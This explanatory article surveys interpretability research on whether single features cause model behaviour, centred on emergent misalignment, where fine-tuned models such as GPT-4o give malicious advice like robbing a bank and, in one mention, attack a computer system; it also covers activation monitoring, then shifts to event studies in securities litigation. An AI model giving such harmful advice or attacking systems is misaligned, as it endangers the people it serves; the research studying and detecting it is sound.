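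Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, for example with or without instructions to show the behaviour. The vectors performed about equally well, but some pairs pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors may share a small part that changes the behaviour, while the rest reflects the prompt format. Even so, changing the behaviour with one vector doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of honesty.

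Steering was more reliable when the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer pointed in a similar direction for each question, and when the two sets of activations were clearly separated along the steering vector. Braun (2026) argues in the longer *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering fails when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. One example would be a behaviour that depends on different parts of the model for different questions, though the experiments can't distinguish this from a single curved representation.

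The evidence on reliability comes mainly from one older model and from multiple-choice questions, but other studies have found similar problems. Braun cites a 2024 study by Tan and co-authors in which steering failed altogether for some behaviours and vectors often stopped working when the prompts changed. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other methods for changing a model's behaviour from within and found them all "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

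### From possible causes to actual ones

If some setting of a feature would change the behaviour, the feature can affect that behaviour. To show that it caused the behaviour on a particular prompt, we also have to show that the behaviour depended on the value the feature actually had. Suppose each unit of a sentiment feature adds 0.3 to the logit of the word "wonderful". Steering at a strength of 20 adds 6 and may fill a review with praise. But if the feature never exceeds 2 in ordinary reviews, it adds at most 0.6 there, and something else must account for most of the praise in them.

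One way to connect the two claims is to check whether the feature varies naturally with the behaviour. The dormant unit in the tiny network has the largest weight on the output, but it fails this check because it is always 0. The disconnected unit passes because it rises and falls with the input, so natural variation isn't enough to show that a feature is the cause.

The effect should also appear when the feature is set to a value it normally takes. For the sentiment feature, that means replacing its value in a gloomy review with its value in a cheerful one. But the network's state can still be abnormal when the feature is within its usual range. In the tiny network, the patched amount along $v$ is exactly what the input 5 would produce, but the full activation, $(3, 2, 1)$, never occurs. So the experimenter also has to check the rest of the activation and the later layers, as Liu and Chen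 do.

Finally, removing the feature should weaken the behaviour. This test can also mislead if the experimenter removes only a direction. For the input 1, setting the amount along $v$ to zero turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0, so $v$ appears to have carried the signal. But setting the first two units to zero leaves the output at 1. For a direction inside an MLP block, removing the whole block is therefore a useful further test. If the behaviour survives, the direction was not responsible, unless self-repair made up for the loss.

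The evidence is much stronger for some directions. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for name order that clearly separated the two orders on ordinary prompts. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the other name more likely on average. After they removed the part of the direction that the name mover heads can't read, patching still lowered the difference by 127.5%. Patching the entire residual stream at that point lowered it by 123.6%. Unlike the direction in the MLP block, this one had a similar effect whether they patched it alone or with the rest of the residual stream.

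## When is a single-cause explanation right?

The direction for name order in GPT-2 small passes several demanding tests, so a single feature can explain at least a simple choice between two names. Researchers have also proposed that single features cause much broader changes in behaviour. The most prominent example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) for a narrow task makes it behave badly in general.

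Jan Betley and co-authors discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. For instance, after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

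### The toxic persona feature

The OpenAI researchers looked for features that could explain the change. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
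2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They increased the steering strength for each of the 40 as far as they could without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature had only the tenth-largest rise in activation. In ordinary text, it activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates most on prompts that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its rise in activation also separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

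Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning would amplify this feature. When the researchers added it to the original GPT-4o, the model got better at predicting the answers in every dataset of incorrect advice and worse in nearly every dataset of correct advice. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens its tendency to imitate a character who would give such advice, including that character's other habits. This single-cause explanation is strong because it covers both why fine-tuning amplifies the feature and why narrow training has broad effects.

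But the other nine features could also cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. Six relate to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice, and three to fiction or first-person stories. The features also differ in the bad behaviour they produce. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models.

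"Misalignment" may be too broad a label to describe a single behaviour with a single cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently.

When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. So a small rise in this feature isn't enough to cause visible misalignment. Perhaps it has to pass some threshold, or other features have to rise with it.

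### Several features that each work alone

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues show the size of the steering effects only in charts, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later gave exact figures for four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects, to remove changes that come from the subject alone. They then picked features that had changed and whose descriptions sounded relevant, and steered with one at a time. They measured the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent, using eight open-ended questions with 30 answers each.

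| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% |

Steering with random features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the choice of feature matters. But the 62% is well above the 35% that fine-tuning on harmful advice produced in the same model, so it doesn't measure the feature's contribution after fine-tuning.

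Suppressing a feature gives better evidence about the fine-tuned models than amplifying it does. In Gemma 2, suppressing a feature for megalomaniac declarations cut misalignment from 17–28%, depending on the subject of the fine-tuning, to about 1%, which suggests that the feature is necessary for the misalignment. But amplifying a different Gemma 2 feature caused the most misalignment, and suppressing that one did not reliably reduce it.

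Vetter and colleagues also reduced misalignment by strengthening a different kind of feature, one for polite expressions of uncertainty. Misalignment after bad medical advice fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. This does not show that a lack of polite uncertainty was the only cause, since a strong enough push towards good behaviour can override many causes of bad behaviour. For the same reason, reducing misalignment by suppressing the megalomania feature below its normal level does not show that this feature was the only cause.

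### Do all misaligned models share a direction?

If one feature causes emergent misalignment, it should have the same effect across models with different fine-tuning, as Anna Soligo and co-authors argued in 2025. They found a single direction by averaging the difference between a misaligned model's activations on bad and good answers. According to Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. Soligo and co-authors also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

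In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how far the shared direction extends. In Soligo's experiments, the directions from different models mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Li and colleagues found a similar 0.77 between versions of the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical and bad financial advice. But the direction from a version fine-tuned on insecure code was almost perpendicular to the medical one, with a cosine similarity of −0.04.

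They then tried ablating directions in the medical version:

| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical version's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code version's | 15.28% |

Removing a direction found in one misaligned model can make another more misaligned. The insecure-code direction seems to have been suppressing bad behaviour in the medical version, though this result comes from one pair of models, and the rate of bad behaviour was low to begin with.

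The format of the training data may explain much of the disagreement. The medical, financial and sports datasets consist of answers to people seeking advice, while the insecure code dataset does not. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The average difference between good and bad answers can reflect their format as well as their malice, so two models might share a persona feature even if their average differences point in unrelated directions. The evidence supports a shared direction only for advice-like datasets.

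*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* asks whether the models also share components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far they moved the model's activations towards its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five of all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

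| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment before | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent, which suggests that these heads matter for misalignment specifically, not just for producing sensible text. By this measure, five heads, a small part of the model, account for most of the effect in two of the three copies. But about a quarter of the misalignment remained in those two, and more than half remained in the medical copy. The test used only nine prompts, and all three copies started from the same model.

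Some researchers doubt that misaligned behaviour has a stable mechanism. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning easily switched models between misaligned and aligned behaviour, while their internal representations drifted back and forth regardless of the direction in which behaviour was changing. The paper suggests that some apparent misalignment may come from surface properties of the data and the evaluation.

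### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Smaller behaviours provide better evidence that a few parts can be enough. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML, 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In a standard grammar task, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and must prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference and kept those with the highest estimates.

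About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave near-perfect faithfulness. Ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour, which is equally important because it means that no large set of backup neurons took over. However, these circuits leave out attention heads, which still have to carry information from the subject to the position just before the verb.

Circuits made from neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from the entries of the MLP block's output, which mixes the activations together. With a better method for estimating contributions, the activation circuits were as small as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had mostly thought that neurons were a poor choice for building circuits, partly because they had used the block's output instead of the activations.

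Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 important neurons for this question and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. Suppressing a group of neurons for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one neuron, which responds to phrases about state capitals, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions they tried.

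The neuron for capitals in general is a good explanation of why the model answers "Austin" instead of "Texas". But it doesn't explain why the model answers "Austin" instead of "Sacramento", because it should promote both. The Texas neurons explain that choice. A single-cause explanation can be right for one comparison and wrong for another, even on the same prompt.

Engineers can also build models that are easier to explain in this way. In a 2025 paper, Leo Gao and co-authors at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits and follow the connections from neuron to neuron. But making a model sparser also made it less capable, and they had trouble scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their results show that compact explanations can be right for models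 designed to have them, but not how often they are right for ordinary models.

### A neuron with one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that ordinary networks are easier to interpret than most researchers believed. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to design flaws in early networks and to weak tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were.

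Cammarata estimates, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by studying what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

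A behaviour can depend on many neurons even when each neuron does only one thing. Suppose 300 neurons do nothing but promote "John", each adding 0.02 to its logit. Each neuron is easy to interpret, and together they add 6 to the logit. But removing any one of them lowers the logit by only 0.02, so no single neuron explains the answer. Shone and Dunlap found something like this for facts, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for related concepts, so the explanation was readable, though it still had to list many neurons.

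An explanation may have to list more neurons as models grow. In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised MLP blocks. They switched off about 92% of the neurons in those blocks, and the average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. These figures are for predicting text in general, so a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons.

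### A number the model can't do without

Some parts of a network are indispensable but don't explain any particular behaviour. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and co-authors reported that removing a single weight out of billions, which they called a "super weight", could leave a language model unable to write sensible text and reduce its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing.

A super weight is necessary for every good answer the model gives, but that doesn't make it a cause of those answers. It is a background condition, like the oxygen in a house fire. It can't explain why the model completes one sentence with "Mary" and another with "John", because both completions depend on it. Its value is also the same on every prompt, so copying it from one run into another would change nothing.

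Removing a part and seeing a behaviour disappear doesn't show whether the part is a specific cause of that behaviour or a background condition for many behaviours. The experimenter also has to check whether unrelated behaviours survive. Haseeb and Tahir did this to some extent by measuring coherence and by trying a short set of mathematics questions, on which the number of right answers changed by at most one.

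A background condition in one comparison can still be the right explanation in another. If a compressed copy of a model writes nonsense while the original works, and compression has damaged a super weight, the damage to that one weight may be the whole explanation.

### Where a single cause is likely

The clearest case for a single cause is one in which the experimenter has built the bottleneck. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Edward Turner and co-authors reduced the fine-tuning behind emergent misalignment to a minimal change in one weight matrix. Such a change replaces the matrix $W$ with

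$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in fine-tuning. For an input $x$, the matrix's output then changes by $(a \cdot x)\,b$. The change depends on $x$ only through one number, $a \cdot x$, and it always lies along the same direction, $b$. Anything that differs between the original and the fine-tuned model has to come from this change.

This single change therefore certainly caused the difference between the two models. But later parts of the model, which fine-tuning left alone, turn the change into bad advice, so the misalignment isn't necessarily stored in that matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more than one matrix. Haseeb and Tahir adjusted the attention and MLP weights throughout the model, so they had to search for the heads that mattered.

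Comparing a model before and after a short round of training also makes the search easier, because anything that stayed the same can be ignored. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They already knew which behaviour to look for, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They expect longer and broader training to require other tools.

If nobody has built a bottleneck into a network, researchers have to find one by experiment. A whole layer is a trivial bottleneck, so a useful one has to be much narrower than the layer, like the direction for name order.

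A single cause is also more likely when there is no redundancy. If removing a part stops the behaviour and leaves other behaviours intact, no other part compensated for its loss. The 200 grammar neurons meet the first of these two conditions as a group, but that doesn't make any one of them a single cause.

A single-cause explanation is also more likely to be right for a narrow range of inputs, since a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts. The questions about state capitals all had the same form, so one neuron could play the same role in each. But a narrow test makes an explanation look more general than it is. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, part of the original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. An explanation that holds for 50 similar questions is little help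 with that.

### Can small parts explain a complex system?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that these favourable conditions are typical. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. In such systems, a great many weak connections jointly produce the behaviour. They also argue that nobody can compress terabytes of model weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. Any compression is also likely to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

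They add that the field has a poor record. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that seemed to carry out one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

The argument about compression is convincing against short explanations of a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation of one comparison, such as why a model outputs "Austin" instead of "Texas", because the comparison leaves out nearly everything else the model can do. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a feature that accounts for most misaligned answers on 44 test prompts may not account for the rare answer that does serious harm.

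Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect and change characteristics such as honesty. But such a pattern is often a single direction in the model's activations, as is the toxic persona feature. A direction can be a single feature and still be spread across many neurons. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to count causes in features or in neurons, and both sides could accept a single-cause explanation at the right level.

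Defenders of work on small parts have better results now than they did in 2025. The grammar neurons pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity, and Shone and Dunlap's facts involve many neurons whose roles a person can still understand. These mechanisms are partial, but a partial mechanism can be real and can correctly predict, for example, which wrong answer the model will give when someone suppresses the Texas neurons. These results don't refute the claim that most complex behaviour resists such explanations, because the tasks are simple and researchers chose them partly for that reason.

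This argument matters less to pragmatists. If suppressing a feature reliably reduces bad behaviour and does little other damage, an engineer can use it without knowing whether it was the only cause. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons steer models about as well as methods that need special training. For monitoring, a reliable warning sign is enough. The toxic persona feature could serve as one because its activation rises before the misalignment test detects anything.

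Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into parts. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating why models misbehave. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, including the growing amount of reasoning that models don't write down.

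The pragmatic defence works only if the intervention is dependable, and ablating the insecure-code direction was not. The direction came from a misaligned model, and ablating it in another misaligned model more than tripled the rate of bad answers, when it should reasonably have made that model safer. The defence is also weaker for some of the work Lindsey describes. When investigators want to know why a model attacked a real computer system, a feature that would have prevented the attack is useful for preventing future ones, but it may not be what caused this one.

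## What must be shown before a price move is attributed to an event?

Investigators who ask why a model attacked a computer system want to know what caused that particular attack. Courts must answer the same kind of question about share prices. If a company's shares fall on the day it corrects a false statement, shareholders who sue can recover only the loss the fraud caused. Their usual evidence is an event study, a statistical test of whether a share's return around an event differs from the return expected without it.

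### Separating a share's move from the market's

In 1969, Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll published the study that set the pattern for later event studies. They examined 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959, according to EventStudyTools, a website about the method. A split replaces each share with several smaller ones, which doesn't in itself make the company more valuable. But some companies raised their dividends at about the same time, which could also move the price.

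In a widely cited survey of event studies, MacKinlay (1997) notes that the 1969 study removed the effect of these dividend increases (excerpted in Sylvester 2023, a US Securities and Exchange Commission court exhibit). So researchers had to deal with confounding events from the beginning. These are other events in the same window that could explain the move.

An event study has four steps:

1. Choose the event and the window before looking at the returns. Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, defines the event date as the day on which the market first learns the news, and recommends keeping the window as short as possible.

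2. Estimate the share's normal behaviour from earlier data, for example the 250 trading days before the window. A common choice is the market model:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return of share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return of the whole market. $\beta_i$ (beta) is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, $\alpha_i$ is the share's average return when the market doesn't move, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the return that the other terms don't explain.

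3. Subtract the return that the model predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt})$$

4. Divide the abnormal return by $\hat{\sigma}_i$, the standard deviation of the leftovers on the earlier days:

$$t = \frac{AR_{it}}{\hat{\sigma}_i}$$

If the leftovers follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Researchers therefore usually call an abnormal return significant if $t$ is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

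For a window of several days, researchers add up the abnormal returns. For an event that happened to many companies, they average them.

The first step prevents the mistake of attributing a chance price move to an event. If nothing unusual happens to a company in a year of 250 trading days, about 12 of those days will still pass the test by chance. Someone who picks out those days and then searches the news, as a journalist does after a bad day in the markets, will usually find something to blame.

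The method also assumes that investors react quickly. MacKinlay reasons that if the market is rational, prices will reflect an event immediately. If investors take weeks to work out what the news means, a short window will capture only part of its effect.

### The same fall in two companies

Suppose a share falls by 6% on the day of an announcement, while the market falls by 2%. With a beta of 1.2 and an $\alpha$ of zero, the share should have fallen by 2.4%, so its abnormal return is −3.6%. Whether that is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves independently of the market.

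| | Steadier company | More volatile company |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −3.6% | −3.6% |
| Standard deviation of the leftovers | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Test statistic | −2.4 | −1.44 |
| Ordinary days with a move at least this large | 1.6% | 15% |
| Significant at the 5% level | Yes | No |

The result for the steadier company shows that something unusual happened to its shares that day, but not that the announcement was responsible. A lawsuit, a rumour or one large seller could have produced the same abnormal return, and the calculation can't distinguish these causes from the announcement. To attribute the fall to the announcement, the researcher has to rule them out with separate evidence.

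Event studies measure how far a price moved but provide no information about whether investors were right to move it. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains to courts that event studies "can do no more than demonstrate highly unusual price changes". It describes a US Supreme Court hearing in a fraud case against the oil services company Halliburton, where Justice Alito asked how accurately event studies could distinguish the effect of the facts in a disclosure from an irrational reaction to them. Halliburton's lawyer wrongly answered that they were "very effective" at this.

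People also misread insignificant results as showing that the announcement had no effect. For the more volatile company, −3.6% is still the best estimate of the day's unusual movement. The test only failed to rule out ordinary variation as the explanation.

### Effects that a test misses or exaggerates

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose that an announcement lowers the steadier company's share price by 2%. The standard deviation of the company's abnormal returns is 1.5%, so an abnormal return must exceed 2.94% in either direction to be significant. The test will detect the effect only if other influences lower the price by at least another 0.94%, which happens about 27% of the time.

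When the test detects the effect, the measured abnormal return averages about −3.9%, nearly twice the true effect, because a return passes the threshold only if other influences also pushed the price down noticeably that day.

Brav and Heaton (2015) argue in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that courts overlook both problems because they have borrowed a method that economists designed for large samples. Academic event studies nearly always average over many companies, which reduces the noise, whereas a lawsuit usually concerns one company and a few dates. If nine companies like the steadier one each made such an announcement on a different day, their average abnormal return would have a standard deviation of 0.5%, and the test would detect the 2% effect about 98% of the time.

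Event studies of a single company can miss large effects. In *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brav and Heaton calculate that for the largest 10% of companies in 2014, an event had to change a company's market value by nearly $900 million on average before such a study could detect it. They say courts that treat a statistically insignificant result as proof of no effect give some frauds a "free pass".

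After the Supreme Court sent the Halliburton case back in 2014, the trial court considered six dates on which the company had allegedly corrected false statements, and found that Halliburton had shown a lack of price impact on five of them. For several dates, the court relied on the price change not being significant at the 5% level. If those tests had as little power as the one for the steadier company, the insignificant results would be weak evidence that the corrections hadn't moved the price.

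A less strict threshold would catch more frauds but also produce more false alarms. At a 20% level, the test would detect the 2% effect a little over half the time, but it would also indicate an effect on 20% of days without one. Brav and Heaton want experts to report the power of their tests, so that a judge can see whether a real effect would have shown up. They don't ask courts to adopt a particular threshold.

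The usual test also assumes that returns are normally distributed, but share returns don't follow a normal distribution closely. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, by Gelbach, Helland and Klick, reports that on US data from 2000 to 2007 the usual test performed poorly both at avoiding false alarms and at detecting real effects. The paper's alternative, the SQ test, compares the abnormal return on the event day with those on the company's earlier days. For example, to test for a fall at the 5% level with 199 earlier days, one sorts all 200 abnormal returns and checks whether the event day's is among the ten lowest.

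This can change the result. Suppose that on 195 of the 199 earlier days, the company's abnormal returns were within 2% of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.8%. On the other four days, they were +8% twice and −8% twice. Those four days raise the overall standard deviation to about 1.4%, so an abnormal return of −2.2% on the event day gives a test statistic of about −1.6, which isn't significant by the usual standard. But only two of the earlier days had lower returns, so the event day is the third lowest of 200, and it is significant under the SQ test. The SQ test is a better measure of how unusual the day was, but it is no better than the standard test at showing why.

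### Significant results on ordinary days

Averaging over many companies works well if each had its event on a different date, because the other news will differ too. It doesn't work if one event affected all of them on the same day, because they were also exposed to the same other news.

Cohn, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Past is Prologue*, measured how much this matters for a common kind of study, in which researchers ask whether an event affected some companies more than others. If a trade deal makes investment more attractive, for instance, companies that invest heavily should gain more from it. Researchers test this by fitting a line through the returns of all companies on the day of the event:

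$$r_i = a + b\,x_i + \delta_i$$

where $r_i$ is the return of company $i$, $x_i$ is a characteristic such as its level of investment, and $\delta_i$ is the leftover. If $b$ is significantly different from zero, they conclude that the event affected companies differently depending on $x$.

Cohn and colleagues fitted this line for each of the 7,811 trading days from 1991 to 2021 and for eight characteristics, including a company's size, its cash holdings and whether its headquarters are in New York. This is a placebo test, which repeats the same analysis where no effect should exist. Any event a researcher might study is absent on nearly all of these days, so a test at the 1% level should report an effect on about 1% of them.

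The actual figure averaged 31.6% and reached nearly 50% for some characteristics. Researchers often adjust for companies in the same industry moving together, but this only reduced the average to 17.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohn and colleagues wrote that typical characteristics were significant at the 1% level on more than 20% of all days.

Their best illustration uses three events from 2019. Companies that invested more had higher returns on the day of a tentative trade agreement between the United States and China, and on the day British MPs voted against leaving the European Union without a deal. They had lower returns after a "Blood Moon" lunar eclipse, which many cultures regard as a bad omen. All three results were significant at the 5% level and in the expected direction. But the relationship between investment and returns was also significant at that level, in one direction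 or the other, on 49% of all trading days that year.

A short calculation shows why a larger sample doesn't help. Let $e$ be the effect of the event on $b$, and $n$ the effect of all the other news that day. The true relationship on the day is then $b = e + n$, and for the estimate $\hat{b}$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{b} - e) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{b} - b) + \sigma_n^2$$

The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of companies grows. The second is the variance of $n$, which does not depend on that number. The usual test includes only the first. If sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and other news has one of 0.3, the usual test will be significant at the 1% level about 42% of the time even when the event has no effect.

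Most of the significant results on ordinary days therefore reflected real relationships rather than chance. On a day when oil prices jump, for example, companies that invest heavily may do better or worse than others. The researcher's mistake is to attribute that difference to the wrong event.

Cohn and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the SQ test. They estimate $b$ for the event day and for 199 earlier days, and call the event-day value significant only if it is extreme compared with the earlier ones. None of the three results from 2019 is significant under this test, even at the 10% level.

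The stricter test has less power. To measure its power, Cohn and colleagues added an artificial effect to real returns, worth 0.25% for each standard deviation of the characteristic. At the 1% level, the simplest version of their test detected the effect on 17% of days, and a version that gives less weight to companies whose shares move together detected it on 48%. When they spread the same effect over five days, the detection rates fell to 3% and 12%, because five days contain more unrelated news than one. This is a strong reason to find out exactly when investors learned of an event.

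Comparing the event day with earlier days also can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that arrive together. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a change in corporate tax rates announced as part of a larger reform. The price move that day may stand out from those on all the earlier days, but the rest of the reform could have caused it.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these tests treat the predicted return as a good estimate of what would have happened without the event. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, analyse what happens when it isn't. In the simplest case, the market is the only outside influence on a share but the researcher has the wrong beta. The abnormal return is then off by

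$$(\beta - \hat{\beta})\,R_m$$

On an average day, when the market rises by about 0.05%, an error of 0.5 in beta distorts the abnormal return by only 0.025 percentage points. On a day when the market rises by 6.5%, the same error produces a false effect of 3.25 points. This distortion has the same sign for every company whose beta is wrong in the same direction, so adding more such companies doesn't remove it. Leaving out another influence on returns, such as company size, has a similar effect.

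Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend replacing the forecast with a synthetic control. This is a weighted mix of other companies' shares, chosen to follow the affected companies as closely as possible before the event. If $R_t$ is the average return of the affected companies on day $t$ and $R_{jt}$ is the return of another company $j$, one looks for weights $\omega_j \geq 0$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t\,<\,\text{event}} \Big(R_t - \sum_j \omega_j R_{jt}\Big)^2$$

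The abnormal return is then the difference between the affected companies' return and this mix's return during the event window. The researcher doesn't have to know which influences matter, because a mix that has moved with the affected companies for a year probably shares most of them. But the relationship has to stay stable, and the event must not affect the companies in the mix.

They tried this on a 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu and others, which examined how the share prices of financial companies with links to Timothy Geithner moved on the news that he would become US Treasury Secretary. The news leaked on 21 November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis. The market rose by 6.5% on the next trading day and fell by 8.4% a week later. The linked companies had an average beta of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for other financial companies, so their shares would have risen more than the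 others' on the first of those days even if the news about Geithner had no effect.

For companies linked to Geithner through his schedule, the estimated effect depends heavily on the method:

| Comparison | Other financial companies | All listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Market and two other standard factors | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Synthetic control | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Only the 0.4% is not significant. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that the original effect may have come from a wrong model of normal returns. Their evidence shows clearly that the simple average was too high, but less clearly that the true effect was zero. The 0.4% has a standard error of 0.7%, so it is compatible with effects of up to about 1.8%. The result also depends on using all listed companies for the mix. This works only if shares outside finance can reproduce whatever was moving financial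 shares in November 2008, which is a strong assumption.

The choice of method hardly matters when the window is short and many companies have their events on different, effectively random dates. The market is then up on some event days and down on others, so the errors largely cancel out. For example, a company's shares usually jump when it is announced that the company will join the S&P 500 index. Estimates of the average jump from five methods ranged from 3.05% to 3.27% for the 1980s and from 4.61% to 4.79% for the 1990s. Fama had earlier given another reason to trust short windows, that expected returns over a single day are close to zero, which leaves little room for error in forecasting them.

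Attributing a price move to an event requires that the event's date be random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu ran simulations in which the true effect was 3% and the researcher's model left out one relevant influence. With random dates, the average error was 0.07 percentage points. When events tended to fall on days when the missing influence was strong, the model's estimate was too high by 2.7 points, nearly twice the true effect.

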